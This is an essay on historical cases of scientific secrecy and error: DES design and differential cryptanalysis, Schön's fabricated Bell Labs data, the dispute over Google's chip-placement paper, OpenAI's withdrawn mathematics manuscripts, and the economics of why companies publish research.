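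Differential cryptanalysis traces the difference between two messages through the cipher. An attacker can't follow a single message far, because the unknown key affects what enters every S-box. To find the difference, the attacker compares the two messages bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The key flips bits in the same places in both messages, so it leaves the difference unchanged.

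Suppose the six bits bound for the first S-box are 010110 in one message and 100010 in the other. Their difference is 110100. Two possible keys give these results:

| Key bits | Inputs to the S-box | Difference between inputs | Outputs | Difference between outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001011 | 011101 and 101001 | 110100 | 0011 and 0100 | 0111 |
| 111000 | 101110 and 011010 | 110100 | 1011 and 1001 | 0010 |

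The outputs depend on the key, but some differences between them are more common than others. Of the 32 pairs of inputs that differ by 110100, eight produce outputs that differ by 0010. An attacker who predicts 0010 will therefore be right a quarter of the time without knowing the key. If the attacker learns that the prediction was right, only 16 of the 64 possible values for those six key bits remain. Other pairs of messages narrow them down further.

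The attacker sees only what goes into the first round and what comes out of the last, and has to predict the differences in between. The most promising pattern uses three neighbouring S-boxes in every other round. Each has to turn two different inputs into the same output, and the chance that all three do so is 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found ways to avoid predicting the first and last few rounds, leaving twelve to predict. Six of those involve the three S-boxes, so the chance of the whole pattern is about 1/234 to the sixth power, or about 1 in 160 trillion.

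That is why the attack needs so much data. Coppersmith gives Biham and Shamir's estimate as 1.6 × 10^14 messages of eight bytes each, or more than 1.2 × 10^15 bytes of chosen plaintext. The plaintext is "chosen" because the attacker selects the messages and gets a machine containing the secret key to encrypt them. At a million messages per second, the encryption would take about five years. Trying all 7.2 × 10^16 keys takes more computation, but the attacker can do it on their own equipment.

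IBM's rules kept the probabilities low. One rule allowed no more than eight of the 32 pairs with a given input difference to produce the same output difference, so the example above is at the limit. Another required inputs that differed in one bit to produce outputs that differed in at least two bits, so that a small change would spread to more S-boxes in the next round. The team also restricted patterns involving three neighbouring S-boxes.

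Readers can check these rules against the published tables. They have to take Coppersmith's word for the date of 1974, but the work of Biham and Shamir, who attacked the cipher, supports his account of the design. They found in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that almost any change to the cipher's structure made it much weaker, which would be an odd coincidence if its designers had known nothing about the attack.

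### A strengthened cipher that looked suspicious

Until researchers rediscovered the attack, outsiders could see that IBM had not filled the S-boxes at random, but they did not know why. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) describes a meeting in September 1976 where experts questioned the cipher's designer. He said that the design rules happened to coincide with some that the government had classified, and that IBM had agreed not to publish them. One participant had found no weakness in the S-boxes, but thought their structure might resemble one that could hide a trap door, a deliberate flaw that would let anyone who knew of it read the messages. The designer replied that IBM had put no trap door in the cipher and had found none in 17 person-years of analysis.

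Most of those present accepted his explanation on the basis of prestige, since he had given them no way to check it. But they agreed that independent checks would be easier if IBM published its rules.

The sceptics' suspicion was reasonable, because someone who doesn't know a secret attack can't tell whether carefully chosen tables were designed to block it or to allow it. Some participants proposed that the bureau, IBM and a professional society of engineers each choose a set of S-boxes, and that the standard combine all three, so that no single organization could plant a trap door. But the combined tables would probably have broken IBM's rules and made DES easier to attack, a danger that IBM had hidden by keeping its reasons secret.

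Part of the suspicion came from the involvement of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The NSA had evaluated the cipher for the bureau, and official accounts of what else it did are hard to reconcile. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the agency had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes but had not tampered with the design, and that IBM had made all the decisions. *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by the bureau's successor, NIST, reports that Walter Tuchman of IBM changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement he had not known about. In 2011 Dickie George, a senior NSA official, gave his agency more of the credit, telling a security conference that "we had to change the S-boxes," according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011).

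In all of these accounts, the changes made DES stronger, and the later attacks support this. The accounts differ on who proposed the changes. IBM may have discovered the attack independently, as the designer suggested in 1976, and still changed some tables on the NSA's advice.

Outsiders did much better at judging the key length, because they had all the information they needed. They knew the key was 56 bits long and could estimate the cost of a machine that tried every key. Critics argued that computers would soon be fast enough. At the 1976 workshop, one participant put the cost at $200 million and said nobody would ever build such a machine. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built one for about $130,000, according to NIST. It found a key in four and a half days on average. The critics were also right to be suspicious of the NSA's influence on the key length.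 The Senate committee had reported that the agency "convinced IBM" a shorter key was sufficient.

Doubts about the S-boxes continued after the disclosure. Coppersmith acknowledged that they were less well protected against linear cryptanalysis, a newer attack by Mitsuru Matsui that needed less data. As far as he could remember, the team had not used a stricter rule that would have helped. Ten years later, in a message to a cryptography mailing list titled *IBM's original S-Boxes for DES?*, Howe (2004) argued that nobody could know whether the designers had been unaware of that attack or had chosen to leave the S-boxes open to it. A company can publish its design rules and show that the S-boxes follow them, but it's much harder to prove that nobody on the team knew of another attack.

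### Commercial and security motives

AT&T's managers were protecting the company's revenue and its control of the network. Customers went without a useful product and got nothing in return, unless the managers were right about privacy. IBM built its secret knowledge into DES, so everyone who used the cipher benefited, including people who suspected the company of sabotage.

But the stronger S-boxes protected those users, and IBM could have published its reasons for strengthening them. Silence served other purposes. Coppersmith writes that differential cryptanalysis worked against many ciphers, and that disclosure would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. That advantage presumably included reading messages that other governments had encrypted with weaker ciphers. IBM also had a business to consider. Alan Konheim, who had been on the IBM team, writes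 in a textbook extract on O'Reilly, *The EFS DES-Cracker*, that the company traded throughout the world and felt obliged to respect the government's wishes.

There was still a serious case for secrecy. If IBM had published the method in 1975, anyone who wanted to break a cipher could have used it at once, while organizations with vulnerable equipment would have needed time to replace it. Outside researchers did not publish the full method until about 1990, so secrecy may have kept it from less capable attackers for fifteen years. It would have done little to stop a foreign intelligence agency that had found the method itself, and nobody outside those agencies knows whether one had.

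The secrecy harmed people who designed other ciphers. The Japanese telephone company NTT proposed one called FEAL in the 1980s, when no one had published a warning about differential attacks. Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a version of it in 1988, and Sean Murphy published a fuller form of the attack in 1990. If IBM had released its design rules without explaining them, NTT's engineers might have copied them, but they or others might also have worked out the method of attack from the rules, which was the NSA's concern.

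A company that trains AI models could face a similar choice if its staff found a way to defeat the safeguards on most models, including its competitors'. If it fixed its own model and kept the method secret, its customers would be safer, but other developers would remain exposed and outsiders would have to trust the company's description of the fix. A confidential check by a third party might help, but only if people trusted the checker. The NSA certified that DES had no known mathematical weakness, but that reassured few people who thought the NSA had planted one.

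Commercial motives can also lead a company to withhold knowledge about safety. Saunders and Levine report that researchers at the American tobacco company Liggett & Myers believed by the late 1970s that they had developed a less carcinogenic cigarette. The company never sold it. In a lawsuit against the industry, the city of San Francisco alleged that Liggett's managers feared a safer cigarette would amount to admitting that their others were dangerous. James Mold, who helped run the research, said that company lawyers attended every meeting about the project after 1975, collected the notes and ordered him not to publish. Unlike Liggett, IBM used what it knew to make the product it sold safer.

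The DES algorithm was also public, so researchers could study its S-boxes for years without IBM's help, and many did. Outsiders could eventually test IBM's explanation of the S-boxes against the S-boxes themselves. Schneier, in *The Legacy of DES*, credits the cipher's publication with creating cryptography as an academic subject, and the first people in the field often began by trying to break DES. When NIST chose a successor, it invited proposals from around the world and let rival teams attack them in public.

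### The secrets that came out

Clark could describe AT&T's decision because the company had kept Hickman's notebook and the managers' memoranda. Coppersmith described IBM's design rules after other researchers had published differential cryptanalysis, when keeping them secret no longer protected much. Historians would not know about either case if AT&T had thrown away the papers and nobody had rediscovered the attack.

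Saunders and Levine collected about forty documented cases of suppressed technology and tried to predict when companies would suppress it. The circumstances varied too much, so they gave up and concluded that people usually recognize suppression only in hindsight. Their collection could not include any secret that a company had successfully kept. An average delay calculated from known cases is therefore probably too short, because the longest-kept secrets may still be secret.

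The motives in the known cases may also be unrepresentative. Coppersmith wrote partly to dispel the rumour of a trap door, and his explanation was flattering to IBM. A company that had weakened its cipher would have had good reason to stay silent. Unflattering secrets are more likely to come from archives, lawsuits or former employees than from the company itself, if they come out at all. This makes it hard to compare older laboratories with current ones. Outsiders can learn that Google DeepMind embargoes some of its papers, but they can't count the findings that never reached a draft.

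## What happened when a trusted laboratory published false results?

Between 2000 and 2002, physicists at Bell Labs published a series of striking papers containing data that one of them, Jan Hendrik Schön, had made up or altered. Neither journal referees nor his colleagues stopped the papers, and other laboratories spent up to two years trying to repeat the results before anyone found proof of misconduct. In more recent cases at AI companies, Google researchers and their critics still disagree about a 2021 paper on chip design, while OpenAI withdrew three mathematics papers in October 2026 within a day of releasing them.

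### Schön's transistors

Schön worked with crystals of organic (carbon-based) molecules, which usually conduct electricity poorly. He coated a crystal with a thin insulating layer of aluminium oxide and put a metal electrode, called a gate, on top. A voltage on the gate pushes charges of the same sign away from the crystal's surface and leaves an excess of the opposite charge there. The surface then conducts as if it contained added impurities, and changing the voltage adjusts the effect.

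The Bell Labs group reported using this technique to turn organic materials into superconductors, which carry current without resistance, and into lasers and single-molecule transistors. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) mentions four news stories the magazine had run on the work between May 2000 and October 2001. In 2001 Schön was an author of a new paper about every eight days.

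Nobody else could reproduce Schön's results. The superconductivity needed an electric field of up to about 80 million volts per centimetre across the oxide layer, but physicists who tried to repeat the work, such as Arthur Ramirez at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reached only about 15 million. Schön made his oxide layers on a machine in Konstanz, Germany, where he had done his doctorate, so his colleagues in New Jersey did not see him make them.

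An outsider whose experiment failed could reasonably blame their own crystals rather than suspect misconduct. In Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002), Ramirez, who had once worked at Bell Labs, pointed out that researchers there had spent several years assembling the necessary expertise. One of them, Christian Kloc, had been working on very pure crystals as far back as 1997.

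Suppose a technique is so difficult that an outside group would reproduce a real effect only one time in five. A failure is 80 percent likely if the effect is real and almost certain if it isn't, so each failure lowers the odds that the effect is real by only about 20 percent. If a trusted laboratory's claim starts with a 70 percent chance of being true, as in the earlier example, four failures lower that to about 50 percent, and ten lower it to 20 percent. Bell Labs' reputation for skill made Schön's claims more believable at the start and made other groups' failures to reproduce them count for less.

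### The matching graphs

Managers at Bell Labs learned of some problems with Schön's work in autumn 2001. Cherry Murray, who directed research in the physical sciences, later said they had attributed the problems to sloppiness and poor record-keeping.

In spring 2002, some researchers at Bell Labs told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, that two of Schön's papers looked alike. One had appeared in *Nature* and the other in *Science*. Each contained a graph of the current through a transistor, and the two transistors were supposed to contain slightly different materials. Any real measurement includes noise, small random wiggles that differ every time, but the wiggles at both ends of the two graphs were the same. Schön said he had mixed up the figures, and published a corrected one.

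Paul McEuen of Cornell found some of the same wiggles in an earlier paper about a third material. He and Sohn then found two more sets of similar curves. The suspect graphs came from six papers, and Schön was the only author listed on all six.

Outsiders' lack of skill could explain a failed replication, but not identical noise in three experiments. Anyone with the journals could check for identical noise by laying one graph over another. But this required comparing several papers, and a referee is normally asked to review only one.

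### The Beasley report

In late May 2002, Bell Labs appointed a committee chaired by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford. Of the other four members, two came from universities, one from Bell Labs and one from a company spun off by Lucent, which owned Bell Labs. The committee received allegations about 25 papers with 20 co-authors and examined 24 allegations in detail. It found misconduct in 16, according to its *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002). It found six others troubling but the evidence not compelling, and the remaining two had no clear connection to a publication.

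The committee had to work without most of the evidence. Schön had deleted almost all of his raw data, reportedly because his computer was short of memory, and he had no working experimental devices left. No colleague had witnessed any of his most significant results. But electronic drafts of many papers survived, and they still contained the data plotted in the graphs.

One graph was supposed to show polythiophene, a plastic, becoming a superconductor as the gate added charge. The committee found that the curves for the two highest levels of charge were the same data, with every value except one multiplied by 3.96. In a graph for the molecule carbon-60, part of the curve came from a formula. Schön admitted the substitution and told the committee that he "felt that a smoother curve would look much better".

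The committee cleared all the co-authors of misconduct, but didn't decide whether the most senior, Bertram Batlogg, should have checked such extraordinary results more thoroughly. It also couldn't determine whether any of the reported effects were real. Schön continued to say he had observed them.

Bell Labs fired him immediately, made the report public and withdrew six US patent applications. It left the co-authors to retract the papers. *Science* retracted eight that autumn, and *Nature* retracted seven the following March.

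The laboratory also began requiring researchers to archive their computer records, to strike out anything they changed so that the original entry stayed visible, and to post every manuscript on an internal server for colleagues to comment on. John Rowell, a former director, recalled that internal review at Bell Labs had once been far more stringent than at universities, and thought that some of the old processes had been "forgotten or abandoned". If he was right, outsiders in 2001 trusted the laboratory partly because of checks it no longer made.

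### Whether the usual checks worked

Most of the papers had passed peer review, several at the two best-known journals in science. Donald Levy, who edited the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, did not blame the referees, because he thought it nearly impossible to evaluate a paper without assuming the authors' good faith. That is a fair defense of referees, who have only the manuscript. Schön's colleagues have less of an excuse, because they could have asked to see his raw data or watched him make a measurement. Batlogg did ask for additional data and experimental details, but said afterwards that this had not been enough.

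One can still argue that science corrected itself in the normal way. Beasley described strong criticism as an ordinary part of the process, and Ramirez thought it would be wrong to change how physicists work because of two unusual cases, Schön's and one at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Physicists tried to repeat Schön's results because they were important, and became uneasy when they could not. The committee reported about four months after Sohn and McEuen had the matching graphs.

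But more than two years had passed since the first suspect paper, and managers had preferred an innocent explanation when they first heard of problems. Even in July 2002, after the matching graphs had appeared in print, the physicists interviewed by Physics Today hoped for the most benign explanation possible.

It's hard to tell how much of the delay was due to Bell Labs' name, since no unknown laboratory made the same claims. Physicists might have dismissed an unknown laboratory sooner, but fewer of them would have tried to repeat its work, and the fraud could have gone unnoticed for longer. Bell Labs' reputation probably led physicists to attempt replication sooner, but made them slower to conclude that the results were false when those attempts failed.

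### Google's chip layouts

In the chip dispute, nobody has shown that the data were false. The two sides disagree about whether a method is better than its competitors, and outsiders can't rerun the original comparison.

In macro placement, a chip designer decides where to put large blocks, such as memory, so that the wires between them are short and the chip runs fast. In June 2021 researchers from Google Brain and one of Google's chip teams reported in *Nature* that they had automated this step with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program divides the chip into a grid and places the blocks one at a time. Another program then positions the small components, and the finished layout gets a score based on the length of the wires and how densely and evenly the wires and components fill the chip. The first program uses these scores to learn better placements.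 The paper reported that the method produced layouts in under six hours that were "superior or comparable" to those of human designers on all key measures.

Some of the doubts came from inside Google, where a 2022 study concluded that simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, did better. The technique makes random changes to a layout, keeping those that improve the score and some that worsen it, so that it doesn't get stuck. A Google committee blocked the study's publication, saying that the experiments did not support the conclusions. In March 2022 the company fired Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineer who had worked on the study, and he sued.

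Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, refereed the *Nature* paper and wrote a commentary praising it. He later changed his mind, and *Nature* retracted the commentary in September 2023, the day after attaching a note about the doubts to Google's paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). By then Kahng and his colleagues had published an unfavourable test of the method. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined their results with the internal study's. He argued that Google's method was slower than simulated annealing and commercial software and gave worse layouts, and that the paper had withheld most of the inputs needed to reproduce it.

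The method's inventors replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that Kahng's group had not tested their method at all. They objected that the group had skipped pre-training, in which the program practises on other chips first, and compared this to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. They also said the group had used 26 processes to collect experience instead of the 512 used in the *Nature* paper, stopped training too early and tested on outdated chip technology.

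The critics then repeated their experiments to meet these objections. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a paper they have since revised, used the pre-trained version that Google released in 2024 under the name AlphaChip. They raised the number of collecting processes to 256, doubled the length of training and added tests on more modern technology. One test used a processor design called Ariane that Google itself had made public:

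| Method | Estimated wire length | Google's score (lower is better) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.94 m | 0.761 | 55 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.80 m | 0.750 | 11 hours |
| Commercial software | 0.75 m | 0.946 | about 1 minute |
| Human expert | 0.93 m | 1.126 | not reported |

Google's published run on this design scored 0.787. The critics got a better score with Google's software, which is good evidence that they used it properly. The table also shows that the score is an imperfect guide, since the commercial program produced the shortest wires but scored worse than AlphaChip.

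AlphaChip won some comparisons. In nine further tests on three designs, simulated annealing gave shorter wires in seven, but AlphaChip did better in six on a measure of whether signals arrive in time. AlphaChip also needed far more computing, about 24 times as much as simulated annealing on one design.

Goldie and colleagues cite Google's use of AlphaChip in three generations of its AI chips, with 10 layouts in the first, 15 in the second and 25 in the third. They argue that the company would not risk a multi-billion-dollar project to defend a research paper. They also cite a blind comparison in 2020, in which Google's engineers preferred AlphaChip's layouts to those of one commercial program on 13 of 20 chip blocks, with three ties, and to those of another on 15, with four ties. But the software companies' licences forbid Google to publish the details of the comparison, and the chip designs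 are secret.

Both sides could be right about what they measured. AlphaChip may work well on Google's chips after training on similar ones, and poorly on the designs outsiders can obtain. Google's use of the layouts shows they are good enough to manufacture, but not whether another method would have done better.

Each side has also accused the other of bad conduct. Markov criticized poorly documented claims in *The False Dawn* and again in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), published in *Communications of the ACM*. Goldie and her co-authors responded that he had not disclosed his part in writing the internal study, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The ACM has attached a notice to his article saying it is investigating his disclosures. *Nature* finished its investigation in 2024, removed the editors' note and published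 an addendum with more detail about the method. Its editors told the Google team that little in the paper needed correcting. The critics were not satisfied, and according to Cheng and colleagues, neither the data nor the code was fully available as of November 2025.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two depended on. OpenAI attached a notice explaining the gap to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others.

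About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. OpenAI would have found this sign error before release if it had translated the argument into Lean, because a proof with a broken step does not compile.

The computer confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. A careless programmer might write the theorem for all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it in Lean, so the mistake would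 be noticed. Accidentally making the statement too easy is more dangerous, because the wrong statement can then have a valid proof.

Xena counts 290 results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code would think the computer had checked more than it had.

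The three withdrawals cover only the errors found in a day, so they do not show how many the collection contained. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected there were more. Releasing hundreds of papers at once also leaves fewer readers for each, and a manuscript on an obscure problem may wait a long time for one. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises to add more Lean proofs to the collection, which would reduce how much people have to read.

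### Why some errors last longer

OpenAI corrected its error in a day, Bell Labs took more than two years, and the argument over Google's paper has lasted more than five years. These times differ mainly because the labs published different amounts of their evidence. Readers can check a mathematical proof, like Hamming's code, entirely from the published text, and anyone who finds a mistake can show it to everyone else. Schön's papers contained enough to expose the copied graphs, but not enough to test the physics. Google's paper compared layouts of chips that only Google could see, and many results in AI safety also depend on models or data that only the company has.

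What a laboratory or researcher would lose by admitting a mistake also matters. OpenAI could withdraw three papers and still have 719. Google had one paper, on a method it was already using in its chips, and Schön would have lost his career.

A company can help resolve doubts about its results sooner by running a test that outsiders would accept. Patrick Madden, one of Google's critics, told Communications of the ACM that the company could run AlphaChip on the public benchmarks itself, and that if it worked "we would all be astonished at how good it is". In autumn 2001, Bell Labs' managers could have asked Schön to make one of his transistors while a colleague watched.

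## Why do companies pay for open research, and why do they stop?

Outsiders could expose Schön because Bell Labs let its physicists publish. But a company that publishes also gives its sound results to competitors for free. Economists call this benefit to competitors a spillover, and they have long asked why any company would accept it.

### What a company gains by publishing

*Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) summarizes the economist Nathan Rosenberg's 1990 explanation of why companies pay for research. Research often produces something a company can sell, and even when it doesn't, it helps the company use science done elsewhere. In the 1910s, for example, DuPont repeatedly failed to make rayon from British patents because nobody on its staff understood them well enough. According to Arora and colleagues, it eventually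 had to form a joint venture with a British manufacturer that did. Scientists who publish and attend conferences also hear about other people's work sooner.

Publishing also helps with recruitment. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts, some of whom had several job offers. Comparing the offers each person received, he found that companies that let their staff publish paid about 25 percent less. A comparison between different people would have hidden this, because the most able scientists tend to get both high pay and permission to publish. Stern's sample was small. *The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that the extra pay they wanted for giving up publishing varied widely, and that some wanted none. More able and better-trained scientists tended to want more, so a company that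 forbids publishing may have the most trouble hiring the scientists it most wants.

Companies also use papers to persuade investors, customers and regulators that they know their subject. Drug companies, for example, show doctors clinical studies to advertise their medicines. A company whose methods become common practice also has some influence over its industry's standards, and less to change when others adopt those standards.

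It's hard to predict which findings will be useful. Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that basic research therefore suits a company with a broad range of technologies, which is likely to find a use for the results "whatever direction the path of research may take". A narrower company may make a discovery that only other firms can exploit. *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, a retrospective essay on Nelson's paper, concludes that most of its points have held up, except that companies have managed to patent some basic results.

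### A simple inequality

Let *V* be what a company earns by using its own findings, *B* the benefits of publishing them, *C* the cost of the research, and *S* the profit the company loses when rivals use the findings. Open research pays if

*V* + *B* > *C* + *S*.

The company could also do the research and keep it secret, which would earn it *V* − *C*. So publishing earns more than secrecy only if *B* is greater than *S*. The table shows three cases with made-up numbers, in millions of dollars.

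| | Monopolist | Close rivals | Close rivals, more useful findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own use (*V*) | 90 | 90 | 120 |
| Benefits of publishing (*B*) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cost (*C*) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Loss to rivals (*S*) | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| Profit from open research | 15 | −40 | −10 |
| Profit from secret research | −10 | −10 | 20 |
| Best choice | Publish | Do no research | Keep it secret |

The monopolist does the research only because publishing brings cheaper recruits and a better reputation, without which it would lose $10 million. When close rivals appear, the same project loses money whether or not the company publishes, so a sensible manager closes the laboratory. If the findings were worth more to the company, it would continue the research but stop publishing. Competition can therefore end open research in two ways, and an outsider who only counts papers can't tell which has happened.

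### AT&T's monopoly and the 1956 decree

In the 1950s AT&T was very nearly the monopolist in the table. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that AT&T owned or controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of local ones. Its telephone companies bought all their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. A competitor who read about a better switch in the *Bell System Technical Journal* would have had hardly any customers for it.

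AT&T was also subject to rate-of-return regulation, under which a company may charge enough to cover its approved costs and earn a limited profit. Telephone customers therefore bore much of the cost of research. When AT&T founded Bell Labs, nobody knew which sciences would help with electrical communication, so the company, which was large enough to take the risk, paid for many of them and assumed that some part of the business would eventually use the results. Often the business didn't use them. A federal investigation in 1934 found that AT&T owned or controlled 9,255 patents and was using inventions from only 4,225.

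AT&T wasn't unusual in this. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, found that the companies that invested in research in the 1920s and 1930s were often large firms in industries with few competitors. They tended to work in fields where American universities were weak, so they could not get the science they needed just by reading published research.

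The government forced AT&T into some of its openness. It sued in 1949 to separate the company from Western Electric, but the Department of Defense considered AT&T vital to national defense and lobbied against a break-up. AT&T and the government settled in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement that required AT&T to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free and to stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

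Watzinger and colleagues measured other inventors' use of the patents by counting how often later patents from other companies cited AT&T's. They compared this with citations to similar patents that AT&T did not own. Over the first five years, the decree raised citations by 17 percent, or about 1,000 citations. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 percent among large, old companies. They estimated that the extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money.

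They found no increase in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. AT&T's telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. The version of the study published in 2020 also found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

Patents are public documents, so anyone could read AT&T's before 1956. The 17 percent therefore measures the value of permission to use an invention, beyond the value of knowing about it. Small firms gained the most, probably because they had been the least able to negotiate a licence.

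The decree reduced both *V* and *S* for AT&T in other industries, because the company could no longer sell products there and so had no profits there to lose. AT&T moved its research towards telecommunications and built less on its own earlier patents. Watzinger and colleagues think the reduction was small because AT&T was still a regulated monopoly.

### The decline of company science

Most large companies never had AT&T's protection. *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, follows 4,608 publicly traded American companies from 1980 to 2006, all of which spent money on research and development and held at least one patent. A search of a database of scientific journals and conference proceedings found 452,297 papers with at least one author from these companies.

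Average publications per publishing company fell by about 60 percent over the period, while average patents roughly doubled. Part of the fall came from new companies that published little. Measured against their own earlier output, companies that had been publishing in the early 1980s still cut their publications by about 25 percent per decade, from roughly 19 papers a year to 14. They cut most in the journals that other scientists cited most, and hardly at all in the least-cited ones.

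Arora and colleagues also estimated how much of a company's stock market value was associated with its papers, after accounting for its patents, research and development spending, and other assets. For companies with established research programmes, each extra paper was associated with about $900,000 of market value in the 1980s and about $295,000 by the end of the 1990s, while the value associated with patents did not fall.

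Acquisition prices suggest that managers came to value science less, so a loss of interest among investors may not be the whole explanation. In the earlier half of 26,884 acquisitions, companies that had published more papers sold for noticeably higher prices. In the later half, papers made almost no difference to the price, though patents were worth as much as before. Scientists whose employers were taken over after 1996 also published less after the takeover, which had not happened in earlier takeovers. Only 836 of the acquired companies had published anything, so the price evidence rests on a small part of the sample.

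The study finds little support for three explanations. One is that inventors no longer needed science, but patents cited scientific papers increasingly often over the period, and the cited papers were no older than before. Another is that research had become more expensive. That should have raised the value of a company's existing stock of knowledge, just as higher building costs raise the value of existing houses, but the value of that stock fell.

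The remaining explanation is that companies did as much science as before but kept it secret. One argument against this is that applied papers should have disappeared first, because they would help competitors most. But publications fell most steeply in the leading journals, which mostly print basic research. A company buying another should also have paid as much as ever for its scientific skill, whether or not the buyer meant to publish. Official spending statistics, which don't depend on publication, show that research fell from 28 percent of business R&D in 1985 to 21 percent in 2009.

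This makes secrecy an unlikely explanation for most of the decline, although the paper acknowledges that it can't be ruled out. The argument may not apply to AI, where basic research papers can also be commercially sensitive. Google's widely cited Transformer paper, for example, described a design that competitors could build.

The published study lists several possible causes of the decline without testing them: companies could buy more inventions from universities and start-ups, faced more foreign competition, had narrowed their range of businesses, or were under pressure from impatient investors. An earlier draft, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), did link the decline to Chinese imports and narrower companies, as Nelson's argument would predict. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues later found in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (2023) that inventions from universities and public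 institutes replaced companies' own and reduced their demand for internal research.

### When rivals use the research

In a 2020 manuscript, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer test the inequality more directly, using data on 3,807 American manufacturers from 1980 to 2015. They use citations in patents to trace who used each company's science. Citations to a company's papers in its own patents count as internal use, which corresponds to *V*. They count citations in other companies' patents as spillovers, *S*, and give them more weight the more the two companies' products overlapped.

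Companies were worth more on the stock market and went on to publish more when their own patents used their science, but the opposite was true when their rivals used it.

A simple comparison could mislead, because a promising field attracts both more research and more citations from rivals. Arora and colleagues therefore used differences in American states' tax credits for research and development, which lead rivals to invent more without making the field more promising. They estimated that 10 percent more citations from rivals went with about 1.5 percent fewer papers, and 10 percent more internal citations with just under 1 percent more papers. They still don't claim to have proved cause and effect. In the abstract of the published version (2021), they write that companies are likely to cut the share of research in R&D as they become more sensitive to rivals using their science.

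Over the period, rivals' patents became about 350 percent more likely to cite a company's science, and the company's own patents became about 150 percent more likely to. By the manuscript's rough calculation, this difference could explain up to 40 percent of the fall in company publications. That figure is probably too high, because the calculation multiplies estimates meant for small changes by very large ones. If the effects compound, as the manuscript's equation implies, publications should have fallen by about 13 percent (4.5^−0.146 × 2.5^0.083 ≈ 0.87), but publications relative to sales actually fell by about 60 percent. Spillovers seem to matter, but most of the decline must have other causes.

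Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher quoted in the manuscript, compared two discoveries to show how much faster rivals had become at building on a discovery. Chester Carlson invented xerography in 1937, and so few others took an interest that Xerox could patent many related techniques around 1950. When IBM's Zurich laboratory announced high-temperature superconductivity in the 1980s, groups at Bell Labs and several universities made important further discoveries within weeks, so IBM would have had to share the field even if it had become a large business.

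### What became of the three laboratories

The US government sued AT&T again in 1974, and this time the suit led to a break-up. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, keeping its long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Labs. It now had to compete for long-distance customers and for equipment orders from telephone companies it no longer owned. In the inequality, *S* rose, and AT&T could no longer count on telephone bills to cover *C*.

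Bell Labs continued to do good research for some time after the break-up. Arthur Ashkin's 1986 method of trapping tiny particles with laser light later won him a Nobel Prize. But in 1996 AT&T put most of Bell Labs into Lucent, an equipment maker that had no telephone monopoly or regulated income. The journal that had published Shannon's and Hamming's papers changed its name several times after the break-up and closed in 2020.

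Court decisions are only part of the reason companies stop paying for open research. DuPont kept its business for much longer, and in the 1960s its central laboratory published more papers in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined. Its managers lost enthusiasm in the 1990s, and the company closed the laboratory in 2016.

Xerox had trouble mostly because its business was narrow. The laser printer was close to copying, and its profits repaid what Xerox had spent on PARC, at least for a time. Personal computers and networks were further from what Xerox knew how to sell, and Apple, Microsoft and 3Com made the money from them. In 2002 Xerox turned PARC into a separate company, which had to find clients for its research, and in 2023 Xerox gave PARC away.

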